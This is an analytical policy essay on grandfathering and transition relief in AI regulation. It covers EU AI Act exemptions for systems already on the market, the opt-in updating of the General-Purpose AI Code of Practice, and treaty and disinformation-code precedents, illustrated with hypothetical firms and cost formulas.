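Even an inefficient exemption might be worth granting if the rule could not pass without it. Taxi owners who paid a lot for their licences may fight a reform that opens the trade to everyone, and Kaplow accepts that compensation could reduce their resistance. If the reform's winners could compensate every loser and still come out ahead, the reform would probably be good. In practice, politicians may compensate only the losers with influence, and may do so for bad reforms as well as good ones. An industry that expects compensation for losing a privilege also has more reason to lobby to get the privilege.

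In case studies of trucking and pesticides, Huber (2011) found that the form and extent of relief depended on earlier policy choices and on the cost to the industry, which depended partly on the industry's make-up and competition. Relief can therefore depend more on an industry's circumstances than on the efficiency test in Shavell's formula. Existing firms may even gain from a strict rule that exempts them, since a ban on new producers, for example, reduces the competition they face. In that case, their support for the rule is poor evidence that it will reduce harm.

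A stricter rule for newcomers can also reduce how many newcomers there are. For example, a rule might require any plant that replaces one of ten equally polluting plants to pollute 90% less. If the cost deters all but one owner from replacing a plant, total pollution falls by 9%. A milder rule that cut pollution by 30% at all ten plants would achieve more than three times as much. Drafters who first choose the strictest possible standard for newcomers, and then exempt everyone else to get it passed, may never notice that a milder rule for everyone could achieve more.

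Under a voluntary code, a firm can decline to sign a revision even if the revision has passed a vote. Exempting Model M could therefore be worthwhile if it persuaded Firm A to accept version 2 for all its later models. The exemption would achieve nothing if Firm A would have signed anyway, or if the exemption also covered Firm A's future models. Every firm with an old model has a reason to threaten to decline, and the other signatories can't easily tell whether such a threat is sincere.

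### Recognising incumbents' use of a shared resource

Groundwater and fisheries raise a different problem, because the people who already use them may have to agree before anyone can limit the total. *Grandfathering* (Damon, Cole and colleagues, 2019), which covers arrangements from long-lasting common property to climate negotiations, found that preferential treatment for existing users removes the incentive to cut pollution before a rule requires it, but is the only possible mechanism in some settings. For example, a fishing fleet might accept a limit on the total catch if each boat receives a share based on its past catch.

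If users expect such a scheme, they can increase their use to claim a larger share. Costello and Grainger show that this can leave the environment worse off than with no regulation. Drafters can prevent this by basing shares on a period before anyone expected the scheme, although users may learn to anticipate that if drafters do it repeatedly.

The US market in sulphur dioxide permits avoided both this problem and the delayed closures that the scrubber exemption caused. As Bialek-Gregory and colleagues explain, the 1990 law gave existing plants free permits based on the fuel they burned from 1985 to 1987. The scrubber exemption ended when a boiler closed, but owners continued to receive permits even after closing their plants, so the permits gave them no reason to keep an old boiler open.

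Signatories of an AI code could apply the same idea to Firm A by crediting it for safety work it had already paid for, or by giving it a larger role in drafting the next version. Firm A would keep either benefit after withdrawing Model M. These concessions would have to outweigh what Firm A would lose by accepting version 2.

### Prospective grandfathering

Much of the dispute over relief arises because investors learn how much protection they have only after spending their money. Serkin and Vandenbergh (2018), in *Prospective Grandfathering*, propose settling the amount of protection in advance. Their example is natural gas, which produces about half as much carbon dioxide as coal per unit of electricity. They wanted power companies to build gas plants quickly in place of coal plants, but expected the United States to need a power supply without carbon emissions by 2050. The owners of the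 gas plants would then object that a ban destroyed their investments.

The proposal adapts a practice from zoning law called amortization, which allows an existing use of land to continue for a fixed time after a new rule prohibits it. A city that bans billboards might give their owners two years to remove them. Most US courts that have considered the practice allow it if owners have enough time to recover a reasonable part of their investment, so larger investments need longer periods. A few states forbid it. One Missouri court reasoned that delaying an uncompensated taking of property does not make it lawful.

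In ordinary zoning, the period begins when the city adopts the ban. Serkin and Vandenbergh would start it much earlier, by adopting a ban on gas plants that takes effect around 2050. An owner who built in 2020 would have about 30 years to recover the cost, and would know this before building. But someone who built in 2045 would have only five years. Serkin and Vandenbergh therefore suggest three stages: the government announces the plan, later bans new plants, and finally applies the ban to every plant. The gap between the second and third stages must be long enough for the owner of the last new plant to recover its cost.

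A distant deadline costs an owner little when it is set. Suppose a plant would earn the same income every year forever and the owner discounts future income at 7% a year. Closing the plant after 30 years removes about 13% of its present value, compared with about 87% if it closes after two years. Advance notice also answers much of Kaplow's objection, because owners can plan for the stricter rule. But a future legislature could repeal the rule, and owners would have decades to lobby for an extension.

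A voluntary code could use the same method. Version 1 might state that a model released under it must meet the security requirements of any later version within twelve months. Firm A would then know the limits of its protection when it signed and could design Model M accordingly. Such end dates have their own problems, but the clause would at least prevent Firm A from later claiming that it expected permanent protection.

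### Four questions about Model M

If version 1 has no such clause, the signatories need another way to decide whether to exempt Model M. They can combine the arguments above into a test with four parts: the cost of refitting, the harm from each year of delay, the sunk cost and the length of notice. An exemption is worth considering if

*R* > *H* × *L*

where *R* is the net cost of refitting, *H* is the expected harm that compliance would prevent each year, and *L* is the number of years the exemption would last. If the inequality fails, the party should comply, and the remaining question is when. A large sunk cost supports a longer deadline if compliance would force the party to scrap an investment it has not yet recovered. The more notice the party had before investing, the weaker that claim becomes.

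To apply the test to version 2's security requirement, suppose stronger security for Model M costs $10 million and Firm A will keep the model's weights for two more years. An exemption then makes sense only if the extra security would prevent less than $5 million of expected harm a year. If a theft would cause $2 billion of harm, the security only has to lower the yearly chance of theft by a quarter of a percentage point to justify its cost. Nobody can measure that chance precisely, but the signatories can focus their debate on whether the security would reduce it by that much. Firm A's cost would be lower if its next model could use the same secure servers.

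Outside testing is the kind of repeated effort that Shavell would not normally exempt. Even after release, a test could lead Firm A to add safeguards to Model M or withdraw it. If the test costs $1 million and Model M will stay in use for two years, the test needs to prevent only $500,000 of expected harm a year to be worthwhile. If Firm A will withdraw the model in a month, the test would have to prevent $1 million of expected harm in that month, and an exemption looks sensible. Since owners of old power plants kept them open much longer than legislators expected, the exemption should depend on Firm A withdrawing Model M on time.

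Neither requirement obliges Firm A to abandon Model M, so the money it spent on training gives it little claim to extra time. Firm A would have to abandon the model only if outside testers found a danger it could not fix. Kaplow's argument applies directly to that loss, because a developer should consider the possibility before it invests. As for notice, Firm A knew when it signed that the code might become stricter, but it could not prepare for specific requirements until it saw a draft. If the draft appeared nine months before version 2 took effect and the new security takes a year to install, Firm A has a reasonable claim to three more months.

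Firm A should not decide these questions alone, because most of the harm from a stolen or dangerous model would fall on other people. Masur and Nash (2010) point out in *The Institutional Dynamics of Transition Relief* that scholars have largely neglected which institution should grant relief. The other signatories also have conflicts of interest, since those with old models of their own would benefit from a generous precedent and those without one might want to burden a competitor. An outside evaluator could estimate the costs and risks using a procedure the signatories agreed on before they knew whose model would need the exemption.

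If Firm A has not begun developing its next model when version 2 appears, it has nothing to refit, so the test does not exempt that model.

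## Exemptions for AI systems and models already on the market

Firm A's code has no rule for Model M. The European Union had to write such rules for its AI Act because companies were already selling many of the products the Act regulates when it entered into force in August 2024. Some of these products must comply by a deadline, and others are exempt as long as their design stays the same.

The Act distinguishes general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, from AI systems, which are finished products that may contain such a model or much simpler software. High-risk systems include those for hiring, education, migration and biometrics, and some built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that develops it and sells it under its own name, must meet requirements on data, documentation, human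 oversight and robustness, and complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets them.

### One sale exempts a whole design

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the requirements were originally due to apply.

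Article 111(2) exempts a high-risk system that reached the EU market before the relevant date, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* points out that the proposal to postpone the rules also moved the exemption's cut-off from August 2026 to December 2027. Stand-alone systems first sold during those 16 months would have had to comply under the original Act, but can now stay exempt indefinitely.

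The exemption applies to a system's "operators". In the amended Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), that term includes the organisations that use, import or distribute a system as well as its provider. An employer that uses an exempt hiring system therefore avoids the Act's duties for users of high-risk systems. The exemption, in Article 111(2), does not extend to the Act's prohibitions. For example, a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers systems already on sale.

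Recital 39 of the amending law, an introductory statement that guides interpretation but creates no duties by itself, explains how the exemption applies to products sold in many copies. Once a company has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling others of the same type and model without further certification, as long as the design doesn't change. The recital calls this a "grace period", although for most private-sector systems it has no end date.

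Congress gave power plants a narrower exemption than recital 39 gives AI systems. It exempted individual boilers, so a utility that built a copy of one of its exempt boilers in 1985 had to fit the copy with a scrubber. The number of exempt boilers could therefore only fall, whereas the number of exempt copies of an AI system can keep growing, and each extra copy costs almost nothing to make.

A company can also qualify more easily than a utility could. Under the Act, a company places a system on the market when it first supplies it in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even if the customer doesn't pay, so one customer with a free licence could be enough. A company that builds a tool for itself qualifies by starting to use it before the cut-off.

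### A hiring system first sold in November 2027

Suppose Firm B sells a French retailer a system that scores job applications on 15 November 2027, 17 days before the high-risk rules take effect. Firm B does not need a conformity assessment, and the retailer does not take on the duties that apply to users of high-risk systems. Firm C, a competitor, makes its first sale on 10 January 2028. It must comply in full, even if its system is fairer and more accurate than Firm B's.

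Firm B sells an identical copy to a German bank in 2029. By 2032, 200 private employers use the system, and Firm B is still selling it unchanged. Every copy is exempt, including those sold more than four years after the rules took effect. Time alone would not end the exemption, even by 2042.

A version that Firm B designs for city governments is treated differently, because providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. The Act would then protect people who apply for jobs at city hall but not those who apply to the bank.

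Firm B might instead market a single system to both groups. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends partly on the provider's instructions and sales materials, so Firm B could hardly deny that it intended the system for public authorities. It would probably have to make the system comply or split it into two products.

Suppose that in March 2032 Firm B adds a new model that scores video interviews. That would almost certainly be a significant design change, so Firm B would need a conformity assessment. Changing the colour of a button would not be a significant design change, but many of the changes software companies make to a product fall somewhere between these two examples.

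Even without such a change, Firm B and its customers would have to obey data protection and employment discrimination law. A rejected applicant might have a claim under those laws, but would not benefit from the checks the AI Act requires before a high-risk system goes on sale. Local pollution rules similarly limited the damage from the coal exemption.

### Exemptions that end on a fixed date

According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, providers of general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. They must do so even if they never change the model.

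Legislators set a much shorter deadline for marking AI-generated content. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so software can detect them. New systems had to comply from 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026.

According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the four-month period was a late compromise. The Commission had proposed six months and the Council, which represents national governments, agreed, but Parliament wanted three.

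Austria, Belgium, Greece, Spain and Poland had opposed the six-month period and wanted no extra time, according to the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a compilation of member states' views from February. Poland argued that platforms and fact-checkers need the marks to identify manipulated content on a large scale. Austria said that providers had already had enough time to prepare, and that authorities could order corrections without imposing fines.

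Poland also offered a compromise in which the duty would begin after three months but the penalties only after six. Drafters of a voluntary code could similarly apply version 2's security requirement to Model M immediately, but let Firm A remain a signatory for some months if it was still installing the equipment.

| Existing product | On the market before | Deadline if the design does not change |
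|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk system | 2 December 2027 | None |
| High-risk system built into a regulated product | 2 August 2028 | None |
| High-risk system intended for public authorities | The date for its type above | 2 August 2030 |
| General-purpose model | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| System that generates content (marking duty only) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The cost of refitting may explain part of the difference. A provider can often add a mark to a system's output without redesigning the system, whereas a conformity assessment may require training data records that the provider never kept. But if the harm continues, a high cost justifies only a temporary exemption.

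Suppose compliance would cost Firm B €2 million once and prevent €500,000 of harm each year. By the same comparison used for Model M, the harm prevented would equal the cost of refitting after four years, which is December 2031 for an exemption that started in December 2027. The break-even point would come sooner if more employers bought the system and the yearly harm grew, but Article 111(2) does not require anyone to redo the calculation.

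### The legislators' reasons and the critics' objections

The European Commission's proposal for the amending law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), justified the postponement by citing delays in preparing technical standards and in appointing national authorities and assessment bodies. Without these, companies would find it harder and more expensive to show that a system complied. The legislators accepted this reasoning, and Parliament approved the amended text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*).

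The exemption is older than the postponement. Recital 177 of the original Act gives reasons for it, including legal certainty, time for companies to adapt, and continued use of existing systems. The amending law adds that providers need enough time and clear rules for products already on sale.

These are good reasons for a delay but weaker reasons for a permanent exemption. A provider that lacks a technical standard in 2026 may have had one for several years by 2032. Continuity of use would justify letting the French retailer keep its copy of Firm B's system, but it is a much weaker reason to let Firm B sell new copies to other employers.

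Spain proposed keeping the exemption but ending it for all high-risk systems on 2 August 2030, the same date as for systems intended for public authorities. It warned that existing systems would otherwise be "devoid of effective regulatory oversight". Spain called the change highly desirable but did not make its support conditional on it. The final law does not include the change.

The Commission had not prepared an impact assessment, because it regarded its amendments as technical and saw no policy options that it could meaningfully compare, although Spain's end date was such an option. It also expected that the amendments would not change how the Act affected fundamental rights, reasoning that they did not alter which systems the Act regulated. That is hard to reconcile with a later cut-off, which lets products first sold in the extra months stay outside the Act permanently.

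In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities raised concerns about how the delay and the extended exemption would affect fundamental rights, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. They had already objected to exempting systems on the market in 2021, when the Act was still a proposal.

Before the final agreement, Soares (2026) interviewed other critics for *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, called the provision "a loophole". He warned that it encourages companies to sell systems before the rules apply, especially the riskier ones, which have the most obligations. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, gave the example of a hiring system that could stay outside it indefinitely. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which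 campaigns against corporate lobbying, predicted that a large share of the high-risk systems sold before December 2027 would never have to comply.

Caroli's example follows directly from the text of the law. Vranken's prediction also depends on how often companies redesign their products, since frequent redesigns would soon end a system's exemption. Lagodinsky's warning is plausible because companies have known the date since July 2026 and have time to bring a launch forward. The Commission's original proposal would have made the date depend on when standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates for certainty, so companies also know exactly when they must make their first sale to be exempt.

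Developers don't always rush to meet such a cut-off. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off for general-purpose models, and so did not get the two extra years to comply. But that exemption was temporary, so it was worth less than an indefinite one.

Another objection is that a company that expects another postponement has less reason to prepare for December 2027. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal*, a statement by a network of digital rights groups, warns that powerful companies can treat the period before a law applies as a second chance to weaken it. However, Firm B can't be sure of keeping its exemption, because the legislators who extended it in 2026 could also add an end date later.

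### How quickly companies replace AI products

The exemption cannot yet have kept any high-risk system in service past the start of the rules, because the first cut-off for those systems is still a year away. Whether it does will depend on the same choice a power plant's owner faced.

For a boiler, the pressure to replace came mainly from rising repair costs. For software, it comes mainly from better alternatives. Suppose that the extra yearly profit from replacing an old system is zero at first and grows by *G* each year. If a replacement costs *k* a year to develop and *s* a year to bring into compliance, the company replaces the old system after *t* years, when

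*G* × *t* > *k* + *s*

Without the compliance cost, it would have done so once *G* × *t* exceeded *k*. An exemption for the old system therefore delays replacement by *s*/*G* years. If compliance costs €300,000 a year and *G* is €100,000, the delay is three years. If *G* is €1.2 million, the delay is three months. An exemption matters less when progress is fast, because the old system becomes obsolete before the exemption does much harm.

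The general-purpose models in popular chatbots probably belong to the fast group. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. After complaints, it soon restored the model for paying customers, then removed it again in February 2026. GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for less than two years in total, compared with more than four decades for some exempt boilers. This is only one case, but it shows that a developer may retire a model that many customers still want, and that attachment to an old model can delay its retirement even without an exemption.

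Other AI products will change more slowly. A hospital may keep an expensive scanner for many years, and its software may stay the same for as long as it works. An employer may prefer a hiring system whose scores stay comparable from year to year. In these cases *G* is small, and the comparison with coal plants is stronger.

The formula also assumes that a company stops selling the old product when it introduces a new one. Firm B could instead sell a compliant system to demanding customers and offer the exempt one more cheaply to everyone else. Fast progress would then do less to phase out the old system.

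Some exempt systems will depend on a model that another company can retire. If Firm B's hiring system sends each application to a general-purpose model on a developer's servers, Firm B must find a substitute when the developer retires that model. The switch would probably be a significant design change, which would end the exemption. Firm B could avoid this by using a model whose weights it can download and keep, so the exemption gives it a reason to choose one.

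Retiring a model doesn't remove every risk, either. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Outsiders can't misuse a model through a service that has closed, but a thief could still steal the stored weights. If Firm A also kept Model M's weights, version 2's security requirement would remain relevant after sales stopped, until Firm A deleted the weights or they were no longer dangerous.

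### Safety updates and the modification trigger

In March 2030, Firm B discovers that its system gives women lower scores than equally qualified men. It could retrain the scoring model, but if that counts as a significant design change, the exemption ends and Firm B must meet all the high-risk requirements. So it might make only a small adjustment to the scores, or do nothing until somebody complains.

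The Act does not define "significant changes in their designs", the phrase used in Article 111(2). Under Recital 177 of the original Act, the phrase is equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change after the system's release that the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment, and that affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose.

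The definition refers to a change that affects compliance, without saying whether the effect must be harmful. Retraining a model to remove bias improves the system but could still count as such a change. Exempt systems also pose a difficulty because they never had an initial conformity assessment under the Act. Firm C can describe planned updates in its assessment and later make them without a new one. Firm B has no such document, so it may have more trouble showing that an update is routine.

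Recital 39 is unclear about minor changes. It exempts later units as long as the design "remains unchanged", but names only a "significant change" as the trigger for full compliance. Firm B can probably make minor changes, since the Article refers only to significant ones. Neither text specifies whether a series of minor changes can add up to a significant one. If they can't, Firm B could replace most of its system in small steps over several years without losing the exemption.

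The Commission said in 2025 that it was preparing guidelines on substantial modification, which could settle some of these questions. If AI providers put off work to protect an exemption, as owners of old coal plants did, users could be left with known faults that a provider would otherwise have fixed.

A software provider has a stronger reason than a utility to make repairs, because a biased or insecure product can lose customers and lead to lawsuits. The greatest danger probably comes from faults that customers can't see or that harm people who aren't customers, such as rejected applicants.

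A voluntary code could reduce the problem by letting Firm A fix safety faults in Model M without losing the model's exemption. Firm A would then have a reason to call every update a safety fix, even one that also made the model more capable. The signatories could require Firm A to report each change and let an outside evaluator test whether the model's dangerous capabilities had increased. If the exemption had a fixed end date, the definition of a safety fix would matter less, because Firm A could gain only limited time by avoiding an update.

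### Downloadable models and the limits of a deadline

A deadline works best if the developer still controls the product. If Model M runs only on Firm A's servers, Firm A can add a safeguard for every user at once or turn the model off. If Firm A has published the weights, people may already have copied them to computers that Firm A can't reach.

The AI Act distinguishes between withdrawing an unsafe system, which means stopping further supply, and recalling it, which means getting it back from users or disabling it. A developer can withdraw downloadable weights by deleting them from its website, but other people may continue to share them, and the developer has no practical way to recall every copy.

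The deadline for marking AI-generated content applies to providers, which limits its effect on copies people have already downloaded. By 2 December 2026, the provider of an older image generator must have taken steps to mark its output. If the provider runs the generator as an online service, all new images can carry the mark, but someone who downloaded it in 2025 can keep producing unmarked images with that copy. The same problem will arise with general-purpose models in August 2027, when their developers can publish missing documentation but can't install new safeguards in copies that other people hold.

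The ban on AI systems that generate sexual images without consent takes into account that providers can't always change copies they have released. Recital 12 of the amending law suggests that providers who keep effective control of a system, for example by offering it through a website, could monitor and report misuse. When people get around the safeguards, the provider's corrective measures should be reasonable for the system and its release strategy, including open-source release. The ban also covers people who use a system to make such images, so authorities can act against a user even if the provider can no longer change that user's copy.

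For an AI code, this makes the release date more important than the date an exemption ends. Suppose Firm A publishes Model M's weights under version 1 of the code, and version 2 adds outside testing a year later. A test might then find that the model gives substantial help with building a biological weapon. Firm A could stop distributing the model and warn the public, but copies people had already downloaded would remain. The test could have prevented the release only if version 1 had required it.

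## Opt-in updating, where each party signs each new version

An exemption settles what happens to Model M, but not to the models Firm A builds after declining version 2. The simplest rule for a party in that position is opt-in updating, under which a revision binds only the parties that expressly accept it.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice uses opt-in updating. The code supplements a binding law, so a company that declines a new version still has legal duties.

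### How the EU code changes

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, will review the code at least every two years, according to the Commission's guidance for signatories. It may also propose an update in response to new technology, new risks or experience with the AI Act. Counting from the code's publication in July 2025, the first review is due by July 2027.

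The AI Office will send any updated text to the signatories and invite them to sign it. A signatory may withdraw at any time. The guidance sets no deadline for answering the invitation and no minimum number of signatures for an update to take effect, so a company that never replies is in the same position as one that refuses.

By early December 2026, the Commission had not published an updated text, and the signatories' joint work still concerned the existing one. The signatories meet in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office. Its fourth meeting, in July 2026, covered how to carry out specific safety and copyright measures, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

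Signatories can refuse to sign a new text, but new interpretations of the old one can still change what their signature involves without being put to them for signing. Commitment 8 of the code concerns who within a company is responsible for severe risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, analyses the four roles that a signatory must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The report adds a detailed checklist and draws on practice in other safety-critical industries. The checklist is not binding, but a signatory that ignores it may have to explain why.

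### What a signature is worth in law

The code creates no duties of its own. The European Commission describes it as guidance on meeting duties that the AI Act already imposes in Article 53 (documentation and copyright) and Article 55 (systemic risk).

Some EU laws give companies that follow an official standard a "presumption of conformity": authorities must assume a company complies until they have evidence that it doesn't. Under *Article 55, EU AI Act*, a provider earns this presumption by following a harmonised European standard, as far as the standard covers the duty in question. Recital 41 of the 2026 amending law, adopted by the European Parliament and Council, states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and grant no such presumption. The OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026) incorrectly says that following the code creates one.

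The amending law also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act and give it "general validity" across the EU. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission consults a board of national representatives, assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and publishes its conclusion. It must also keep monitoring whether the code achieves its objectives. Providers may rely on a code that has passed this assessment. The 2025 text passed an earlier assessment that August, although Digital Policy Alert notes that it remained subject to monitoring and possible adaptation.

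### What happens to a company outside the code

A provider that doesn't adhere to the code must show that it complies by "other adequate means" and report its measures to the AI Office. The European Commission also expects the provider to explain why those measures are enough, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the code's measures. If the code called for an outside evaluator and the provider used its own staff, it would have to explain why the staff's findings deserve the same trust.

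The AI Office may also send the company more requests for information and for access to test its models, because it will know less about what the company does. These requests can continue throughout a model's life and cover later modifications.

A gap analysis compares a company's measures with the code even if the company rejected it. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* likewise notes that the code informs how the Commission assesses non-signatories' alternatives. A stricter update could therefore raise the Commission's expectations of all companies, as long as the update stays within what the Act requires.

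It is too early to tell how much heavier the burden on non-signatories is in practice. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office expected providers to have either signed the code or complied with its three chapters in another way.

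Companies that sign still face such questions. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, how many safety incidents they had had and how they had changed their practices in response. The AI Office tries technical discussions with companies before it uses formal powers, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. If it does the same with non-signatories, the threat of extra requests may not worry them much.

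One advantage of signing expired after the first year, during which the AI Office promised to treat signatories that had not yet implemented every measure as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine any provider that breaches its duties up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company that declines an update in 2027 would therefore give up less than one that refused to sign in 2025.

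### Who has signed, and who has left the list

Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the code was published, that it would not sign, according to Khayat, a lawyer at UGGC Avocats. In September 2026, the European Commission's list of signatories still did not include Meta or the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. xAI had still signed only the safety and security chapter.

Meta did accept a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, according to De Biase's *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (2026). More than 180 organisations had signed that code by the end of July, Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. That is about nine times the number of full signatories to the general-purpose code, but it doesn't prove that companies prefer lighter commitments, since far more companies produce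 or publish AI content than build general-purpose models.

The European Commission's list of full signatories to the general-purpose code shrank from 28 in April 2026 to 21 by September. Eight organisations dropped off, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, and AI Studio Delta joined. None of the eight was a large developer. The Commission gave no reason. The eight may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have removed them because they did not build general-purpose models.

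### A signatory that stays on the 2025 text

The guidance covers companies that sign the code, leave out a chapter or withdraw, but not a company that signed the 2025 text and then declines an update. The guidance does not cancel that company's signature, but whether the signature remains useful depends on the Commission's assessment of the 2025 text.

The Commission could continue to treat the 2025 text as adequate. The company would then keep its simpler route to compliance, and other signatories would have little legal reason to accept a stricter version. The Commission could instead conclude that, because of new risks, only the update covers the Act's duties. The company's signature on the 2025 text would stand, but it would have to prove compliance by other means, much as Meta does.

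A compromise would follow the treatment of xAI, which loses the benefits of signing only for the chapters it left out. A company that declined an updated safety chapter could still rely on the copyright chapter. For safety, its gap analysis could cover only the differences between the old and new texts. If the update added only a requirement for outside testing, the company would just have to explain how it achieved the same result without outside testers.

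The guidance also leaves open whether a new company could still choose the 2025 text after an update, and which text would apply to models already on sale. The public list does not show a version or signature date beside each name. If the Commission keeps that format, readers in 2028 will be unable to tell which companies accepted the update.

### Treaties with two versions in force

Governments have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI companies have. Article 40 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the standard rule for amending a treaty with many parties, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Every party has the right to help negotiate an amendment. The amendment binds only the parties that accept it, and the old treaty continues to govern relations between a party that doesn't accept it and everyone else.

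If countries P, Q and R have a treaty and only P and Q accept an amendment, the new version applies between P and Q, while the old one applies between R and each of them. If country S joins later, the new version applies between S and both P and Q, and the old one applies between S and R, unless S states a different intention.

Air travel treaties have been updated this way. The Warsaw Convention of 1929 limited what an airline owed for a passenger's death or injury to 125,000 gold francs, and the Hague Protocol of 1955 doubled the limit. The United States stayed with the original for decades, so the treaty limit for an international journey depended on which version the countries of departure and destination had both accepted.

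In *Chubb & Son v. Asiana Airlines* (2000), a dispute over cargo from South Korea, a US appeals court found that the United States and South Korea had no version of the treaty in common, because the United States had accepted only the original and South Korea only the amended version. The Vienna rule avoids such gaps by treating latecomers like country S as parties to the old version as well, in their dealings with countries that never accepted the amendment.

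Splitting a treaty into pairs works for airline liability because each journey connects particular countries, but it would not work for AI safety. Firm A cannot guard Model M's weights to one standard for the signatories of version 1 and a higher one for the signatories of version 2, because a thief who steals the weights can harm all of them. An AI code therefore has to assign one version to each developer, or at least to each model. It can still adopt the treaty rules that every signatory may help negotiate an update and that newcomers start on the latest text.

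### The EU disinformation code, 2018 to 2025

The EU has already revised one voluntary technology code to make it stricter. In 2018, Facebook, Google, Twitter and several advertising bodies signed a code of practice on disinformation, covering areas including political advertising and fake accounts. Microsoft and TikTok joined later. The Commission found in 2020 that signatories applied the code unevenly and had no common indicators of success. The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2021 that the code had failed to hold platforms accountable.

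In June 2022, 34 organisations signed a much more detailed text with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. All five large technology companies that had signed the 2018 code also signed the new one, so the stricter wording led none of them to leave or to stay on the old text. However, each signatory could choose which commitments to accept, and the EU was about to adopt the Digital Services Act, a law that would require large platforms to reduce risks such as disinformation whether they signed or not.

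Twitter withdrew from the code in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought the company. It no longer had to report under the code, but the Act's duties for the largest platforms still applied to it when they took effect that August. In December 2025 the Commission fined the company, by then called X, €120 million for breaching the Act through its misleading verification badges, its archive of advertisements and its restrictions on researchers' access to data. The fine was not a penalty for leaving the code, but it shows that a company that leaves a code is still bound by the law behind it.

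On 1 July 2025, the code became a formal code of conduct under the Act. The Commission can use it as a benchmark for whether a large platform has done enough about disinformation, and the platforms' yearly independent audits check the commitments they accepted. Under recital 104, if a platform refuses to take part without a proper explanation, the Commission can count that against it when deciding whether it broke the law. The guidance on the AI code contains no equally direct warning.

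Before the conversion, the platforms had to confirm which measures they still accepted. In early 2025, Democracy Reporting International, a research and advocacy group, found that the largest services had dropped nearly a third of the measures they had accepted in 2022, with the deepest cuts in support for fact-checking. Google told the Commission that it would not build fact-checks into its search results or YouTube.

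The prospect of audits probably made some promises look riskier. Politics may have mattered as much, since Meta announced in the same month that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Either way, a platform could remain a signatory while dropping much of what it had promised. Anyone judging the next version of an AI code would need to count both the companies that sign and the measures each one accepts.

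### Keeping version 1 open or closing it

The drafters of a stricter version have to decide whether the old one should remain available. Suppose ten identical firms have signed version 1, and each removes 20 units of risk by following it. Version 2 would remove 40 units per firm. If version 1 stays open, four firms move to version 2 and six stay, so together they remove 4 × 40 + 6 × 20 = 280 units.

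If version 1 closes, every firm must choose between version 2 and no commitment. Assuming firms without a commitment do nothing, seven firms must then accept version 2 to match the 280 units.

| Version 1 after the revision | Firms on version 2 | Units removed by each other firm | Total removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision takes place | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| Stays open | 4 | 20 | 280 |
| Closes | 4 | 0 | 160 |
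| Closes | 6 | 0 | 240 |
| Closes | 7 | 0 | 280 |
| Closes | 6 | 10 | 280 |

Closing version 1 is therefore a bet on the six firms that would have stayed. If *n* of them move and each of the others keeps precautions worth *r* units, closing does at least as well as staying open if

40 × *n* + *r* × (6 − *n*) ≥ 120

The 120 on the right is the total the six firms remove under version 1. If firms that refuse the new version drop all their precautions, three of the six must move to it to keep the total at 120 after version 1 closes. If refusers keep half their precautions, two moves are enough. If they keep all of them, the total stays at 120 even if no firm moves.

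The last case is closest to the EU's position, because a company that loses its status as a signatory must still comply with the AI Act. The Commission could therefore close the 2025 text at less risk than the signers of a pact not backed by law, such as the White House Accord. The difference in risk depends on whether the AI Office enforces the Act as carefully against companies outside the code as against signatories.

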